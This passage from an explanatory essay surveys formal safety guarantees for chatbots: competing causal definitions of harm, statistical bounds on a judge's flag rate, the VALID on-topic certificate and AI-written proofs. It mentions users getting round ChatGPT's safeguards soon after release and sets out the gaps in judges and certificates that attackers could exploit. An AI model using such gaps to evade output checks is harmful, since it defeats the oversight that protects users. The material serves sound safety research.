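Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. Treatment 1 never makes a patient worse off. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived untreated. Beckers and colleagues also compare the treatments with each other. Under treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them, or 16% of all patients. Beckers and colleagues count every death under treatment 2 as harm, because the treatment killed the patient before the disease could.

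Treatment 1 is better under both definitions, and doctors also prefer it. But a regulator who allowed harm to at most 12% of patients would approve both treatments under one definition and neither under the other.

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. The same objection applies to a limit on harm compared with doing nothing, because a chatbot that stayed silent when a user described the symptoms of a stroke would satisfy that limit. In reply to the earlier paper, Richens and colleagues point out that a stricter version of the Beckers definition is almost the same as their own, except that it adds a cut-off and takes the largest harm over all possible defaults.

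A causal definition of harm still requires a world model, because someone has to work out what would have happened otherwise. Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether an act caused harm is computationally intractable in general, but they expect this to matter little because real cases involve few variables. That is plausible for a car crash or a choice between two treatments, but much less so for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what millions of readers do.

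### Bounding how often a judge flags an answer

Developers can also leave harm to a judge, either people or another model, and measure how often the judge flags an answer as harmful. They collect prompts like those they expect from users and generate an answer to each for the judge to check. If the judge flags none of 30,000 independent answers, the developers can be 95% confident that the true rate of flagged answers is below 0.01%. A service that gives a million answers a day could still produce nearly 100 flagged answers daily.

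This method needs no description of the harmful set and works for a model of any size. But the bound is about flags, and

> P(harmful) ≤ P(flagged) + P(harmful but not flagged)

The second term on the right depends on the judge's mistakes. Estimating it requires a better judge or people who closely review a sample of the answers that passed. Adding a second judge helps if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses 1% of harmful answers, both miss only 0.01%. Two models trained on similar data will probably miss many of the same answers, so the improvement may be much smaller.

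The bound also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers look for prompts that differ from them. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although testers had evaluated it for several months.

### Certifying the subject of an answer

A guarantee that holds for every prompt would not need the assumption about attackers. Emde and colleagues provide one for a different requirement, that a specialised chatbot stay on its subject. Their method, VALID, combines a capable general model L with a small "guide" model G trained only on texts about the permitted subject.

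1. L writes an answer y to the prompt x.
2. The system calculates L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide produces the same text without any prompt.
3. It accepts the answer if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), where N is the answer's length in tokens and k is a chosen constant.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer.

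The system therefore never returns an answer whose probability under L is above that limit. Since it makes at most T attempts, its probability of returning y satisfies

> P(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y), for every prompt x

The guide never receives the prompt, so no attack on L changes the right-hand side for a given answer. For example, suppose k is 5, T is 1 and an answer about tax fraud has ten tokens. If a medical guide gives each token a probability of 0.001, then G(y) is 10⁻³⁰ and the bound is about 10⁻¹⁵. For a medical answer of the same length with a probability of 0.05 per token, the bound is about 110, which doesn't restrict the answer because a probability can't exceed 1.

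The drawback is that the system also rejects good answers. Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, using a general model with eight billion parameters and a guide about one fortieth of its size. The limit in the table applies to each answer in a test collection on other subjects.

| Limit on each off-topic answer | Score on a medical benchmark |
| --- | --- |
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
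| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Each limit applies to a single answer, so the total probability of giving some forbidden answer can be much higher. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service with 10 requests per second could use a limit of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. That is right for one particular answer, but a plan for tax fraud can be worded in far more than a million ways. If a million different forbidden answers each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, the service would give one every 100 seconds.

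Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the total probability of all forbidden answers is the natural quantity to bound, but they can't calculate it because the set of those answers is too large and nobody can describe it precisely. In their tests, 95% of the off-topic answers had bounds below 10⁻¹⁰, so the true total may be small, but the certificate doesn't prove this.

The guide doesn't use the prompt, so it can't identify "once a year" as a bad answer to a question about showering. Emde and colleagues suggest addressing this by training the general model to repeat the subject in its answers. A more basic problem is harm within the permitted subject. A recommendation of ten times the correct dose is still medical text, and the guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The researchers therefore expect their method to stop a model from discussing other subjects,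 but not to align it with what people want.

This guarantee is still useful for a customer service assistant with a narrow job. It helps much less with a general chatbot, which is allowed to discuss almost anything.

### Cheaper proofs and the remaining work

The labour of writing proofs used to be a strong practical objection to all of these guarantees. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues noted that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised work, and they expected AI to do much of it.

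In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). AI has also been used to build tools for neural network verification. Ladner and colleagues list a verifier called vibecheck, which its developers created with an AI coding tool in two months and which came second of 13 in the field's 2026 competition.

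Fermat's Last Theorem was a good target for a computer proof partly because its statement fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means. A reader can check that the computer proved the right statement without following the proof. There is no comparable statement of "this advice is harmless". In 2024, Dickson had already distinguished writing proofs from writing models and specifications, expecting AI to help with the first but finding much less evidence that it would soon help with the second.

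Even when proofs are easy to produce, software can also be only one of several risks. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but not that the landing would succeed. One analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of the risk.

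Ammann draws a similar conclusion for ARIA's programme, that as proofs scale up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also using AI to criticise a proposed specification, or to find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. Such a search might have found the missing headings in property 3 of ACAS Xu. It would also find many cases where the two definitions of medical harm give different results, but people would still have to decide which result they want. ARIA's programme therefore also funds research on how the people affected by a system can agree on acceptable risks.
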